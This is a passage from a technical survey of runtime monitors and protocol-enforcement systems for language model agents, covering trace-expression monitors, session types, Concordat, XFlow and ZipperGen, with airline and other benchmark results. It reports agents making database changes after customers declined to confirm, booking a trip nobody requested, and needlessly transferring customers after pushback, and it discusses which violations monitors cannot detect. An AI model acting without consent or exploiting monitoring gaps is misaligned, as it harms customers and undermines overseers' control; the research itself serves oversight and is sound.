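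The RV4Chatbot paper also leaves generative chatbots to future work, because they may have no intents for a monitor to read. A language model agent's tool calls are easier to monitor than its replies, because a tool call resembles an intent with its parameters. The harness could check each call at the point where RV4Chatbot checks an action. Free-text messages would still need a classifier, which could misread "The refund looks fine to me" as the receiving model could.

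### Dividing the work among several monitors

A single monitor that receives every event can check any of these protocols, but it may become a bottleneck in a large system and may be impossible to set up when the agents belong to different organisations. The alternative is to give each agent its own monitor and derive that monitor's rules by projection, keeping only the events that involve the agent.

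Some protocols can't be fully checked when monitoring is divided this way. In an example from the DecAMon paper, either Alice asks Dave for a meeting or Carol asks Bob for one, but not both. Each request is legal on its own, so if both women send their messages, no individual monitor can detect the violation. Violations of a required order can also go undetected. If a supervisor must file an approval with the finance office before the agent calls the payment service, no individual monitor can determine which happened first, because no participant takes part in both events.

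DecAMon, an algorithm written in Prolog, searches a trace expression for critical points, which are pairs of events that share no participant even though the protocol makes them alternatives or puts one directly after the other. For each pair, DecAMon places one participant from each event under the same monitor. In the refund example, it could group the supervisor with the agent and leave the finance office and the payment service with their own monitors. If the supervisor sends the approval directly to the agent, no grouping is needed, because the agent takes part in both events. Ferrando and colleagues proved that the grouped monitors detect a violation of a critical point exactly when a central monitor would.

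A protocol often has many valid groupings. For one with 15 agents, in which three independent conversations must finish before three others start, DecAMon found 5,632 in about two minutes on a 2015 laptop. It found the first in 9 milliseconds, and one is enough if the designer has no preference.

These results treat sending and receiving a message as one event, but messages take time to arrive, which makes "before" ambiguous. *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* gives the example of Alice, who cancels Bob's apartment on a booking platform and then reserves Carol's. Carol receives the reservation before Bob receives the cancellation, so the platform charges Alice for a night at Bob's, although she sent the messages in the right order. The protocol's designer has to choose whether the first message must leave before the second leaves, arrive before the second arrives, or arrive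 before the second leaves. When DecAMon treats sending and receiving as separate events, it puts Alice, Bob and Carol under one monitor even for "Alice writes to Bob, then to Carol", because Bob's monitor alone can't verify that Alice sent what he received. Assumptions about the network can relax this requirement. A harness that handles all messages itself avoids the problem, but independent agents connected over the internet don't have one.

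### Events the monitor cannot see

A monitor may also miss events altogether. In the bookshop example, Alice asks Barbara by WhatsApp to buy a book, Barbara emails Carol, and Carol asks the warehouse by WhatsApp. Suppose the monitor can read WhatsApp messages but not emails. If the protocol includes the email, the monitor raises a false alarm when Carol writes to the warehouse, because it hasn't observed the email that should come first. If the designer removes the email, the protocol still requires Carol's message to follow Alice's, although the two messages have no participant in common. A central monitor can check this order, but separate monitors for Alice and Carol can't.

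Ancona and colleagues automated this adjustment in 36 lines of Prolog. The designer specifies how likely the monitor is to observe each type of event and sets a threshold. The program keeps events above the threshold compulsory, removes those with a likelihood of zero and makes the rest optional. They tested it on an auction protocol in which the monitor observes half of the purchase messages. These messages became optional with a threshold of 0.7 and remained compulsory with a threshold of 0.4.

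Making events optional when they may not reach the monitor is reasonable if the monitor only watches a system and should not raise false alarms, but it is dangerous for a gate. If the supervisor's approvals sometimes fail to reach the monitor and the program makes them optional, the new protocol also accepts a payment that nobody approved. A gate in front of a payment should still require the approval and query the supervisor's system again when it is missing.

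Probabilistic trace expressions let a monitor estimate which events it missed. In the 2026 version, Ancona and colleagues leave the expression unchanged and attach probabilities to the events possible in each state. Their example is a Mars rover that is due to receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover acts on its own, the next message is a routine ping with probability 0.90, an order to drive at top speed with probability 0.05, an order to stop with probability 0.03, or an order to drive slowly with probability 0.02. If no message arrives, the monitor records a gap and keeps all four resulting states, weighted by these probabilities.

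Later events narrow the possibilities. Suppose the next message returns control to the rover, which is legal only if Earth had taken control. Then only the three orders can explain the gap, and their weights add up to 0.10. The monitor does not scale them up to 1, because the missing message may have been a ping and the new message a violation. The model contains no estimate of how often anyone breaks the protocol, so the remaining 0.90 is not the probability of a violation. A gate would need such an estimate to turn these weights into a decision.

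The number of possible states also grows quickly. In an example with four rovers, two gaps in a row leave four states, with weights of 0.42, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.09. The method requires one gap for each missing event. The rover meets this condition because its messages follow a timetable, but a log of tool calls usually does not show how many events are missing. The probabilistic version does not yet support parameters, so it cannot compare the amount approved with the amount paid. Ancona and colleagues list parameters, an analysis of how much computation the method needs, and trials in real settings as future work.

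### No published trial on tool-using language model agents

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have run a trace-expression or RML monitor on a tool-using language model agent. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando proposed runtime verification as a guard for systems driven by language models, but did not build one. He later built AgenticRV and tested it with a temporal-logic monitor and a hand-written program (*One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando 2026).

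Other groups that monitor tool calls use different languages. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses a form of temporal logic, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded traces against temporal specifications. Oroboro's rules, from *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, look similar to trace expressions but come from hardware verification. The same handoff rule could be written as the trace expression `xferToGreeting:sayHello:xferToWeather:ε`.

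An RML monitor accepts JSON events from any program, and a harness could send it each tool call before execution, so the notation is not the obstacle. But the existing experiments can't show how a language model would respond to a rejected call, whether it would still complete the task, or how often a monitor would block a harmless step. In RV4Chatbot, the developer wrote the chatbot's responses in advance, and after a false verdict the chatbot waited for the user, whereas a language model agent would choose another action.

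## Concordat and XFlow: tools offered according to protocol state

Two systems from 2026 enforce protocols on tool-using language models, and their developers measured the effect on task success. Concordat, a Python library released in October, uses the protocol state to decide which tools the model can see. It builds on typestate and session types, which programming-language researchers developed for programs that can be checked before they run. XFlow, which appeared in June, compiles a readable protocol document into a program that directs one or more agents.

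### Typestate and session types

In most programming languages, an object's type determines which operations it supports. In 1986, Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini proposed typestate, which makes those operations also depend on the object's current state. For example, a file supports `read` only while it is open. A compiler that tracks typestate rejects a program that could read a file after closing it.

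Session types, which Kohei Honda introduced in 1993, apply the same discipline to a conversation. Part of the refund procedure could look like this as a conversation between two programs:

```
agent:        !Propose(Int) . ?{ Approve . !Pay(Int) . end,  Refuse . end }
refund desk:  ?Propose(Int) . !{ Approve . ?Pay(Int) . end,  Refuse . end }
```

The sign `!` marks a message the program sends, `?` marks one it receives, and braces list alternatives. The refund desk chooses whether to approve or refuse, and the agent must handle either. The two types are duals, meaning that swapping sending and receiving turns one into the other. If each program type-checks against its own type, the two programs exchange only expected messages and cannot deadlock.

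### Why a language model needs a monitor

A type checker inspects source code, for example to confirm that an agent's program contains a branch for handling a refusal. A language model has no such branch to inspect, because it generates its response when the refusal arrives.

In *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021) studied conversations in which at least one party is a black box of this kind. Their tool, STMonitor, turns a session type into a monitor that sits on the channel between the parties. The monitor forwards each message if its label and data types are correct, and otherwise halts the conversation. A developer can also attach conditions to the data. If `a` is the amount proposed, the condition `[p == a]` on the message `Pay(p)` would stop a payment of 400 euros after a proposal of 40.

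They proved that these monitors are sound, meaning that they never blame a program that conforms to its type. A complete monitor would catch every program that a type checker rejects. They proved that no monitor can be both sound and complete, except for the empty protocol `end`. For example, suppose an agent program handles approvals but has no branch for refusals. As long as the refund desk approves, this program sends the same messages as a correct one, so a monitor that rejected it would also reject the correct program. A program that never sends its proposal also goes undetected, because the monitor can't distinguish it from a slow one.

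A language model may respond to a refusal by requesting the payment anyway. The monitor can block that request, but a hundred clean runs that all ended in approval give little evidence about what the model would do after a refusal.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues also found that their monitors increased the average response time by about 5% for web requests, 7% for a widely used mail server and 34% for a dummy mail server that discards every message. The relative overhead is highest where the server does almost nothing, so it should be smaller for language models, which usually take much longer to respond than a mail server.

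Bartolo Burlò has since written *llmcontract*, a monitor for language model agents available through PyPI, the Python package index. According to its PyPI page, it adds the verdict `Unrecognized` for free text. The software that classifies the customer's replies reports this verdict if, for example, it can't determine whether "I suppose so" means yes. The monitor then stays in the same state, and the agent can ask again.

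The surrounding software can still undermine such a monitor. In the forum thread *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, a reviewer found that the version for LangChain, an agent framework, kept the protocol state in ordinary memory, so the state would disappear whenever a workflow paused for a person's approval and resumed later. Developers also had to write the code that paused for approval, and they could forget to do so. The next version saves the state with the workflow and pauses automatically.

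### How Concordat defines a protocol

*Concordat*, by the independent researcher Milad Sikaroudi, adapts typestate to an agent that no compiler can check. The developer writes the agent as a Python class whose methods are tools. A short annotation on each method gives the state in which the model may call it and the state that follows. From these annotations, the library builds a protocol:

*P* = (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*)

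Here *S* is a finite set of states, *A* is a finite set of actions, *s*₀ is the initial state and *F* is the set of final states. The transition relation *δ* maps a state and an action to the set of states that may follow. The model may take an action in a state only if *δ* is defined for that pair. Sikaroudi's example is a refund agent:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| start | `verify_identity` | verified, denied |
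| verified | `propose_refund` | awaiting approval |
| awaiting approval | `approve_refund`, which a person decides | refunded, denied |

The identity check returns true or false, and the result determines which of the two states follows. When the developer defines the class, the library verifies five conditions:

1. The protocol has at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every allowed action leads to at least one state.
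4. Every state is reachable from the initial state.
5. Every state can reach a final state.

The fifth condition rules out dead ends, but it does not ensure that a run finishes. The supervisor may never answer, and if the protocol has a cycle, the model could repeat it until its budget runs out.

The states carry no data. The model passes an amount to `propose_refund` and again to `approve_refund`, and the protocol doesn't require the two amounts to match. The supervisor would see the second amount, and the developer could compare the two in the method's code.

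### Enforcement, human decisions and budgets

On each turn, Concordat looks up the allowed actions and sends the model only the tools for those actions. It also disables parallel tool calls so the model can't request a second action before the first has changed the state. If the model calls a hidden tool anyway, it receives an error and the tool doesn't run.

In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the tool list. Sikaroudi added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and each tool result now ends with the currently allowed actions.

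The model can request a human step but cannot decide its outcome. The application supplies a function that shows the request to a person and returns "approve" or "reject". Each answer leads to a different state.

Each agent also has a budget for tokens, tool calls and dollars. If an agent with 50,000 tokens hands work to another agent with an allowance of 20,000, it keeps 30,000, so the two can't both use the same tokens. An early version accepted negative allowances, so the first agent could hand over minus 10,000 tokens and end up with 60,000, until Sikaroudi fixed the bug.

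### The inheritance check

A company might provide a compliant refund agent as a Python class and let each department extend it with its own tools. In Sikaroudi's example, someone writes a subclass, `FastRefundAgent`, with an additional tool, `instant_refund`, that leads directly to the state "refunded". Concordat rejects this class when the developer defines it, before any model runs.

To find the problem, the library explores the child's protocol and records which states the parent could be in at each point. Both begin in the state "start". The action `instant_refund` moves the child to "refunded", but the parent has no such action, so its only possible state is still "start". Since "refunded" is also one of the parent's states, the child has reached it by a route that the parent does not allow. The error message lists the three steps that the child skipped.

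A department could still add a fraud check, `check_fraud`, that leads from "verified" to a new state, "screened", where the agent may propose a refund. The parent's possible state remains "verified" during the extra step. The proposal then takes both protocols to "awaiting approval", and the library accepts the class. The child may also drop some of the parent's options, but any decision the parent assigns to a human must stay with a human.

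The check compares the names of states and actions and ignores the code inside the tools. By Sikaroudi's definition, a child could add a tool that pays the customer and then returns to "verified". The library would accept this tool because the child enters only states that the parent could also be in. The check protects against careless extensions but does not replace a review of new tools.

### The airline experiment

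Sikaroudi tested a much simpler protocol on all 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark series that includes τ²-bench. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The protocol has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The agent can look up information in both but can change the database only in "confirmed". A customer message that contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the protocol to "confirmed", and any other message moves it back to "chatting". The experiment did not test human decisions, budgets or inheritance.

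A language model plays the customer and normally confirms changes readily, so Sikaroudi told it to act as if in a hurry. When the agent first asked for confirmation of a change, the customer had to push back without saying yes, for example with "just do it and stop asking". If the agent asked again, the customer agreed, so an agent could complete every task within the policy by asking twice.

The comparison agent was the benchmark's standard agent, which sees all tools at all times. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran the tasks three times, and the results include the 128 task-runs that both agents completed. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, ran the tasks once.

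| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Unconfirmed changes | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 50 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 26 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first Haiku run, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and the benchmark still gave it full reward in 8 of them because the database ended up as expected. Sharma and colleagues found the same scoring flaw with AgentPex, but here the customer had just declined to confirm the change.

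Other violations caused real errors. In one task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and objected when GPT-4.1 asked for confirmation. The standard agent then booked a trip that nobody had requested. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, received one and made the correct change.

Concordat rarely had to reject a call. In the first Haiku run, the model tried to change the database without confirmation only once. Otherwise, it almost always used the tools it was offered, which suggests that hiding a tool avoids most of the repeated, rejected calls that a gate alone might produce.

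With Haiku, the Concordat agent cost less than the standard agent, at $1.49 against $1.70 when customers cooperated and $1.64 against $1.76 in the first run under pressure. It sent fewer tool descriptions on each turn. With GPT-4.1, it cost more, at $3.47 against $3.13, because its conversations under pressure were longer.

### How much the airline results show

Concordat has zero violations by design, because its gate uses the same keyword test as the metric and blocks exactly the changes that the metric would count. The informative results are the standard agent's violations and the effect on task success. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes and found only two doubtful cases, in which the customer had said "go ahead".

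The keyword test is also a poor measure of consent because it accepts "yes, but not that one" and a yes to an unrelated question. After a yes, the agent can call any tool that changes the database, with any arguments, until the customer writes again. Agenra is stricter here because it marks an approval as used before the tool runs. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real deployments.

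Haiku passed seven fewer task-runs with Concordat. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. A rough 95% interval for the change in pass rate, treating task-runs as independent, is −12 to +1 percentage points. The standard agent's passes include runs in which it broke the rule.

The Concordat agent failed 13 task-runs that the standard agent passed, 11 of them because it transferred the customer to a human after repeated pushback. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to its prompt, telling it that pushback is neither a yes nor a reason for a transfer. In the GPT-4.1 run, which used this prompt, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. Because the model changed along with the prompt, the experiment can't show how much the new sentences helped.

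The standard agent never received Concordat's additional instructions, so it is also unclear how many violations the instructions alone would have prevented. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence from a different benchmark. On 115 tasks, a confirmation rule in the prompt reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models but lowered task completion by 13–17 points.

When the customers cooperated, neither agent broke the rule, and both passed 44 of the 50 tasks with Haiku. Similarly, according to PyPI, Bartolo Burlò's monitor found a violation of the confirmation rule in only 11 of 1,755 successful τ²-bench runs (0.6%). The rates under pressure, 23% of task-runs for Haiku and 26% for GPT-4.1, come from customers who all push back in the same way, so they are not estimates of how often agents break the rule in practice. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*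 (2025) offers a more varied test, with simulated customers who insult, threaten or hurry the agent.

### XFlow's protocol documents

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *XFlow*, start from a broader question: which parts of a workflow should remain in the prompt, and which should the harness control? Their protocol documents combine both. Headings divide the work into stages, ordinary text gives the agents context, and marked blocks contain the rules that the system executes. A refund stage could look like this in simplified form:

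```
symbols:
  amount:
    type: number
    source_policy: service_agent_only
    commit_policy: requires_human

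## Propose a refund {#propose}
Read the complaint and choose a fair amount.

actor:  uses: service_agent   reads: [complaint]   writes: [amount]
flow:   goto pay when amount <= 100
        goto second-review when amount > 100
```

A compiler translates the document into a typed program and rejects references to missing stages, agents or symbols (the named values that stages share). It also checks that each agent writes only what the document allows. None of these checks corresponds to Concordat's fifth condition, so a protocol could pass them and still contain a stage with no way out.

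While the program runs, each symbol moves through several states. If the agent returns 40 as the refund amount, the value is first "proposed". XFlow checks that this agent may set the amount and that 40 is a number, and the value becomes "validated". The policy requires a human decision, so the run pauses, and the value becomes "committed" only when the supervisor approves. If the agent had returned "forty euros", the value would have failed validation. A later proposal of 400 would need its own approval.

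This ties the approval to a specific amount, which Concordat's protocol doesn't do. The protection works only if the payment stage takes the amount from the committed symbol and not from the model's text. XFlow also tracks which values depend on others. If the refund amount changes, a tax calculated from it becomes stale and the program recalculates it.

In XFlow, each agent response contains free text and a separate structured event, such as a tool call or a returned value. The system logs the text but acts only on the event. A reviewer that wrote "the refund looks fine to me" would therefore not approve the refund unless it also returned the value the protocol requires, though the model can still return the wrong value.

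### XFlow's results

Li and colleagues tested XFlow on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ³-bench, which the software company Sierra released in March 2026. Sierra says in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement that the benchmark corrects many of the older tasks, including ambiguous ones and some with wrong expected actions. Li and colleagues compared a ReAct agent, which runs a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls, with the same agent plus XFlow's protocol rules. They counted a run as compliant if it satisfied the constraints they had extracted from the benchmark's policy text.

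| Model | Domain | Passed: ReAct | Passed: XFlow | Compliant: ReAct | Compliant: XFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retail | 65.5% | 63.2% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Airline | 61.2% | 62.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Telecom | 56.1% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Retail | 87.6% | 85.8% | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Airline | 81.6% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 93.9% |
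| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Telecom | 99.1% | 100.0% | 63.7% | 100.0% |

Compliance rose in all six comparisons, while task success changed by at most about four points. In the telecom test with DeepSeek, the ReAct agent completed nearly every task but broke a constraint in more than a third of the runs. XFlow removed all of these violations without lowering task success.

The other gains involve few runs. The airline domain has about 50 tasks, so DeepSeek's improvement from 87.8% to 93.9% amounts to about three runs. The policy text is also the natural source for the protocol rules, so the rules and the metric may overlap, as in Concordat's experiment. Even so, three of the six XFlow scores remain below 100%. XFlow can block a tool or only nudge the agent towards the missing step, and the agent can ignore a nudge.

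Li and colleagues also report a "conditional pass" rate, which they define as the share of runs that both pass and comply. In every row, however, the reported rate equals the pass rate multiplied by the compliance rate, which gives the true share only if passing and complying are independent. For DeepSeek's telecom runs, the product is still close to the true share because almost all of them passed.

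A pair of airline runs shows that the same exchange can pass or fail depending on how consent is defined. A customer wanted to change a passenger's surname, and the ReAct agent asked whether the date of birth was still correct. The customer replied, "Yes. No other changes needed. Just update the name." The agent made the change, and the metric counted this as a violation because the agent never asked for permission. The XFlow agent asked for explicit permission before acting. Concordat's keyword test would have allowed the ReAct agent's change because the customer's reply contains "yes".

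XFlow raised the success rate of a coding agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 77.4% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems. The protocol lets the agent submit its work only after a local test has passed. In one case, the agent found the right place in the code but turned a number into text, and the local test failed. The agent submitted this faulty patch when it ran without XFlow, but with XFlow it received an error message, corrected the patch and solved the task. Enforcing the order of steps improved the result here, probably because it gave the agent another attempt and a reason to use it.

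XFlow also improved accuracy on CorpusQA, a test of questions about long collections of documents, by 2.4 points with Qwen and 0.9 points with DeepSeek. These gains come from calculation rules rather than the order of steps. For example, the protocol counts money as "cash used" in investing only if the net cash flow is negative, a condition that the comparison system did not apply.

### What each system leaves to the model

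Concordat removes the tools that the protocol currently forbids, and the model decides which of the remaining tools to use, what arguments to give them, and what to tell the customer. This suits open conversations in which only a few actions need protection. Connecting the airline protocol to the benchmark took about 120 lines of code, and the agent's ordinary behaviour remained mostly intact.

XFlow takes more of these decisions away from the model. The program uses the values in its symbols to choose the next stage, and within a stage the model sees only the inputs the protocol lists. The model still reads the complaint, judges what is fair and fills in the amount. The developer has to divide the work into stages and define the shared values in advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult for exploratory tasks.

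The difference also affects how the two systems handle long waits. XFlow saves the current stage, the shared values and any pending approval, so a refund can wait overnight for a supervisor and continue after a restart. Concordat can resume a conversation while its program is still running, but Sikaroudi leaves approvals that outlast the program to future work.

XFlow coordinates groups of agents through one central program that holds all shared state. A Concordat protocol covers a single agent, although that agent can hand work and part of its budget to another. Sikaroudi suggests adding projection from a global protocol, which would let several agents and people follow a common procedure.

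## ZipperGen: local agent programs derived from one global workflow

In XFlow, one central program directs every agent. Agents that run in separate processes need their own programs, and these programs must be compatible. If one agent waits for a message that no other agent will send, the run may never finish. ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework from researchers at Université Paris-Saclay, generates the local programs from one global workflow. It draws on older research on multiparty session types and message sequence charts.

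### Global types and projection

Unlike the two-party session types behind Concordat, multiparty session types start from a global type, which lists the messages between all roles. The end of the refund procedure could look like this:

```
agent -> supervisor: propose .
supervisor -> agent: { approve . agent -> payments: pay . end,
                       refuse . end }
```

Projection keeps only the messages that a role sends or receives. For the supervisor, this leaves the local type "receive `propose` from the agent, then send `approve` or `refuse`".

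Projection fails for the payment service. The service should receive `pay` after an approval and finish after a refusal, but it takes no part in the supervisor's choice and cannot determine which branch applies. If it waits for `pay`, it will wait forever after a refusal, and finishing without waiting would make it miss the payment request after an approval.

Projection algorithms combine such branches with an operation called merge. *What is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) describes two common versions. Plain merge requires the branches to be identical for an uninvolved role. Full merge also accepts branches in which the role receives different messages from the same sender. The refund protocol passes full merge if the agent sends the payment service a `cancel` message after a refusal, because the service can then wait for either `pay` or `cancel`.

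Projection is easy to get wrong. Masters and Yoshida proved eight published algorithms correct and showed that four others break type soundness, the guarantee that programs which pass the type check follow the global type. Even with a correct algorithm, a role may wait forever. If the agent and the supervisor can keep negotiating while the payment service waits, the system is still free of deadlock, because those two can always take another step. To ensure that every role eventually gets its turn, the global type must also be "balanced", which rules out loops that can postpone a role's next step indefinitely.

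### Message sequence charts and realizability

A message sequence chart is a standard diagram from telecommunications that shows one run. Each participant has a vertical line, called a lifeline, on which time runs downwards, and arrows between lifelines represent messages. A high-level chart describes many runs by connecting several charts in a graph with branches and loops.

Such a graph is realizable if separate agents can follow local programs that together never get stuck and produce exactly the specified runs. The earlier example, where either Alice asks Dave for a meeting or Carol asks Bob, but not both, is not realizable. Neither woman can tell whether the other has already sent her request, so any programs that allow each request also allow both.

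No algorithm can decide for every high-level chart whether separate agents could carry it out. *Asynchronous Multiparty Session Type Implementability is Decidable* (Stutz, 2023) proves that an algorithm exists for global types in which a single sender makes each choice, provided that the protocol can always reach an end. This algorithm can require a great deal of computation. The usual projection algorithms are fast, but the paper shows that they reject some protocols that separate agents could carry out.

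### The ZipperGen language

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, designed ZipperGen so that developers never face this question. The language restricts how a workflow can express choices, and projection adds whatever messages the agents need to follow them. A workflow *P* has one of six forms:

```
P ::= ε                            do nothing
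    | msg A(x) -> B(y)             A sends x, and B stores it as y
    | act A: y = f(x)              A performs the action f
    | P1 ; P2                      P1, then P2
    | if c@B then P1 else P2       B chooses a branch
    | while c@B do P1 exit P2      B decides whether to repeat P1
```

An action can be a language model call, a tool call or a human decision. ZipperGen treats all three as opaque typed functions, so the workflow specifies the types of an action's inputs and outputs, but not how the action produces the outputs.

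The `@` sign marks the owner of each branch and loop. Only the owner evaluates the condition, using its own variables. A developer can't write "either Alice asks Dave or Carol asks Bob" without stating who decides.

The model has less freedom in ZipperGen than in Concordat, where it chooses among the tools it is offered. A ZipperGen agent's local program calls the model, stores the answer in a variable and moves on to the next step. If the model replies "skip the supervisor", the program just stores those words. The model doesn't choose the next message, so there is no forbidden call to reject.

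This control applies to whole actions, not to what happens inside them. If `execute_plan` starts a coding agent with a shell, everything the agent does there counts as one step in the workflow. A company would still need a way to check and block the agent's individual tool calls.

### How polling fails and a control message helps

Bollig and colleagues illustrate projection with a workflow for four participants. The Reviewer is a person. In simplified notation, it reads:

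```
Planner: write a plan and decide whether it needs review
if needs_review @ Planner:
    Planner -> Reviewer: plan
    Reviewer: write a critique
    Reviewer -> Orchestrator: critique
else:
    Planner: record that there was no review
Planner -> Executor: plan
Executor: carry out the plan
Executor -> Orchestrator: result
Orchestrator: write a summary from the critique and the result
```

An obvious way to run this is polling, where each agent checks its incoming channels and handles whichever message arrives first. If the plan needs review, the Planner sends it to the Reviewer and then immediately to the Executor, so the two can work at the same time. Suppose the Executor finishes before the Reviewer reads its copy, and the Orchestrator takes the result from its channel.

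No continuation can now turn this run into one the workflow allows. The Orchestrator must receive the critique before the result if there is a review, and only the result otherwise. When the result arrives first, the Orchestrator can't determine whether there is a review. It might write its summary with the default critique, "no review", while the Reviewer is still reading.

ZipperGen's projection makes the Planner announce its choice. The Orchestrator's local program becomes:

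```
receive the review decision from Planner
if the decision is "true":
    receive critique from Reviewer
receive result from Executor
write the summary
```

Each pair of participants has a separate channel for each direction, and messages on a channel arrive in the order sent. An early result from the Executor therefore waits in its channel until the Orchestrator has received the critique. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents submitted finished work before their peers had replied. A receive step that waits for those replies would prevent this.

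The critique reaches the Orchestrator but never the Executor, so the review doesn't delay the plan. If the plan were to pay a refund, the payment could go out before the Reviewer had read anything. Projection preserves the order the developer wrote, so to require approval first, the developer has to place the payment after the approval, for example in a branch that the supervisor owns. ZipperGen would then automatically notify the payment service of a refusal, which is the message that was missing from the global type above.

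### The coin-toss loop

Bollig and colleagues use a small loop to examine whether a cleverer projection could do without these additional messages. Participant A tosses a coin. Each time it shows heads, participant B performs one local step and A tosses again, so the number of B's steps must equal the number of A's rounds.

The workflow contains no messages from A to B. Without added messages, B receives nothing whether a run has two rounds or three, so it can't tell whether to stop after two steps or three. Any correct implementation must therefore send B a signal. ZipperGen sends "true" before each round and "false" at the end, which makes *k* + 1 control messages for *k* rounds.

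ZipperGen replaces the merge check with control messages. Under session types, the developer has to make sure that uninvolved roles can follow each choice, and projection fails if they can't. ZipperGen sends the choice to every other participant that appears in either branch, so projection always succeeds. Bollig and colleagues cite an earlier library, HasChor, that also broadcasts the value of each condition.

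### The correctness theorem

Let ⟦*P*⟧ be the set of complete runs that a global workflow *P* allows, each represented as a message sequence chart. Let *D* be the collection of local programs that projection produces from *P*, and ⟦*D*⟧ the set of complete runs of those programs. The function *erase* deletes the control messages from a run. Bollig and colleagues proved the following for every well-typed *P*:

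1. For every run *M* in ⟦*P*⟧, there is a run *N* in ⟦*D*⟧ with *erase*(*N*) = *M*.
2. For every run *N* in ⟦*D*⟧, *erase*(*N*) is in ⟦*P*⟧.

The local programs can therefore produce every run the workflow allows, and they complete no others. A corollary is that *D* is deadlock-free, meaning that every partial run of the local programs can be extended to a complete one.

*Choreographic Programming* (Acclavio, Manara and colleagues, 2026) explains that proofs of this kind are hard because the global view contains more information about cause and effect than any single process has. In ZipperGen, the difficulty arises when one part of a workflow follows another, because the Executor may already be working on the second part while the Reviewer is still in the first. The central lemma, which gave the system its name, shows that the slower participants can always finish the first part consistently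 with what the others have already done.

Bollig and colleagues checked all their results in Lean 4, the same proof language that Agenra uses for its core. The Lean proofs cover the formal language and its projection, not the Python code that implements them. They also rest on several assumptions:

- The workflow is well typed. For example, the values in a message must fit the variables that receive them.
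- Messages arrive, and those on the same channel arrive in order.
- The theorem covers only runs that end, so every loop must eventually stop and every action must return.
- Ordinary messages can't imitate control messages, which carry a reserved type of tag. The theorem needs this assumption, but the deadlock corollary does not.

The corollary guarantees only that a run can finish. The proof treats both outcomes of every condition as possible, whatever the variables contain. A loop that repeats until two models agree is therefore deadlock-free even if they never agree and it runs forever, because it could exit at each round. The corollary also does not guarantee that the program running the agents gives each of them a turn.

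### Wrong answers and silent participants

As with other protocols, none of this depends on how good the models' answers are. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers who use ZipperGen still need to check the task itself separately and make assumptions about scheduling and whether actions finish.

Missing replies are a more awkward gap, because they look like a deadlock to the user. If the Reviewer never answers or a model call hangs, the Orchestrator waits for the critique indefinitely. Polling would at least have produced a summary, though perhaps the wrong one. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. A developer could put a time limit inside the action so that it returns a value such as "no answer" when time runs out, which the owner of the next branch could handle.

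The Python implementation can record messages, decisions and action results in a database. If the workflow crashes and somebody restarts it, it replays that record and continues from there, so an approval already in the database doesn't have to be requested again. The Lean proofs don't cover this recovery.

### Two models agree on a diagnosis

In a longer example, two language models read a patient's notes and judge whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. Each makes its first assessment without seeing the other's. They then exchange verdicts and reasons and reconsider, until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they still disagree, the workflow returns "unknown".

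The first model, LLM1, owns the loop. Only LLM2 needs to follow its decision, because the user takes no part in the rounds. The workflow fixes the number of messages exactly:

| Rounds of reconsideration | Ordinary messages | Control messages | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| *k* | 3*k* + 4 | *k* + 1 | 2*k* + 2 |

Control messages thus add about a third to the traffic in a long discussion. The review workflow has four ordinary messages when there is a review and two when there isn't, and the Planner adds two control messages, one to the Reviewer and one to the Orchestrator. The overhead is small in either case, because a control message contains a truth value and a tag, which ordinary code reads without using model tokens.

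Ordinary code limits the number of rounds by increasing a counter after each one. ZipperGen's theorem does not guarantee this limit, and a faulty counter could let the discussion go on forever. The workflow also can't stop the models from agreeing too early on a wrong diagnosis, as agents often did in the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied. Bollig and colleagues present the example as an illustration and report no test of its diagnostic accuracy.

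### Workflows written by a planning model

When the right division of work isn't known in advance, ZipperGen lets a developer declare a planner action, in which a language model writes a new workflow while the system runs. The model receives a task description, the input values, the names of the available workers and a list of actions it may use. It can write only a straight sequence of steps unless the developer explicitly allows branches, loops or new actions.

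ZipperGen parses the workflow the model writes and checks its types and data flow. If the workflow passes, ZipperGen projects it into local agent programs and runs them with the same guarantee against deadlock as a handwritten workflow. This guarantee doesn't require model checking, which searches the possible runs of a protocol for errors. Writing one global workflow is also much easier for the model than writing several programs and matching every send with a receive across them.

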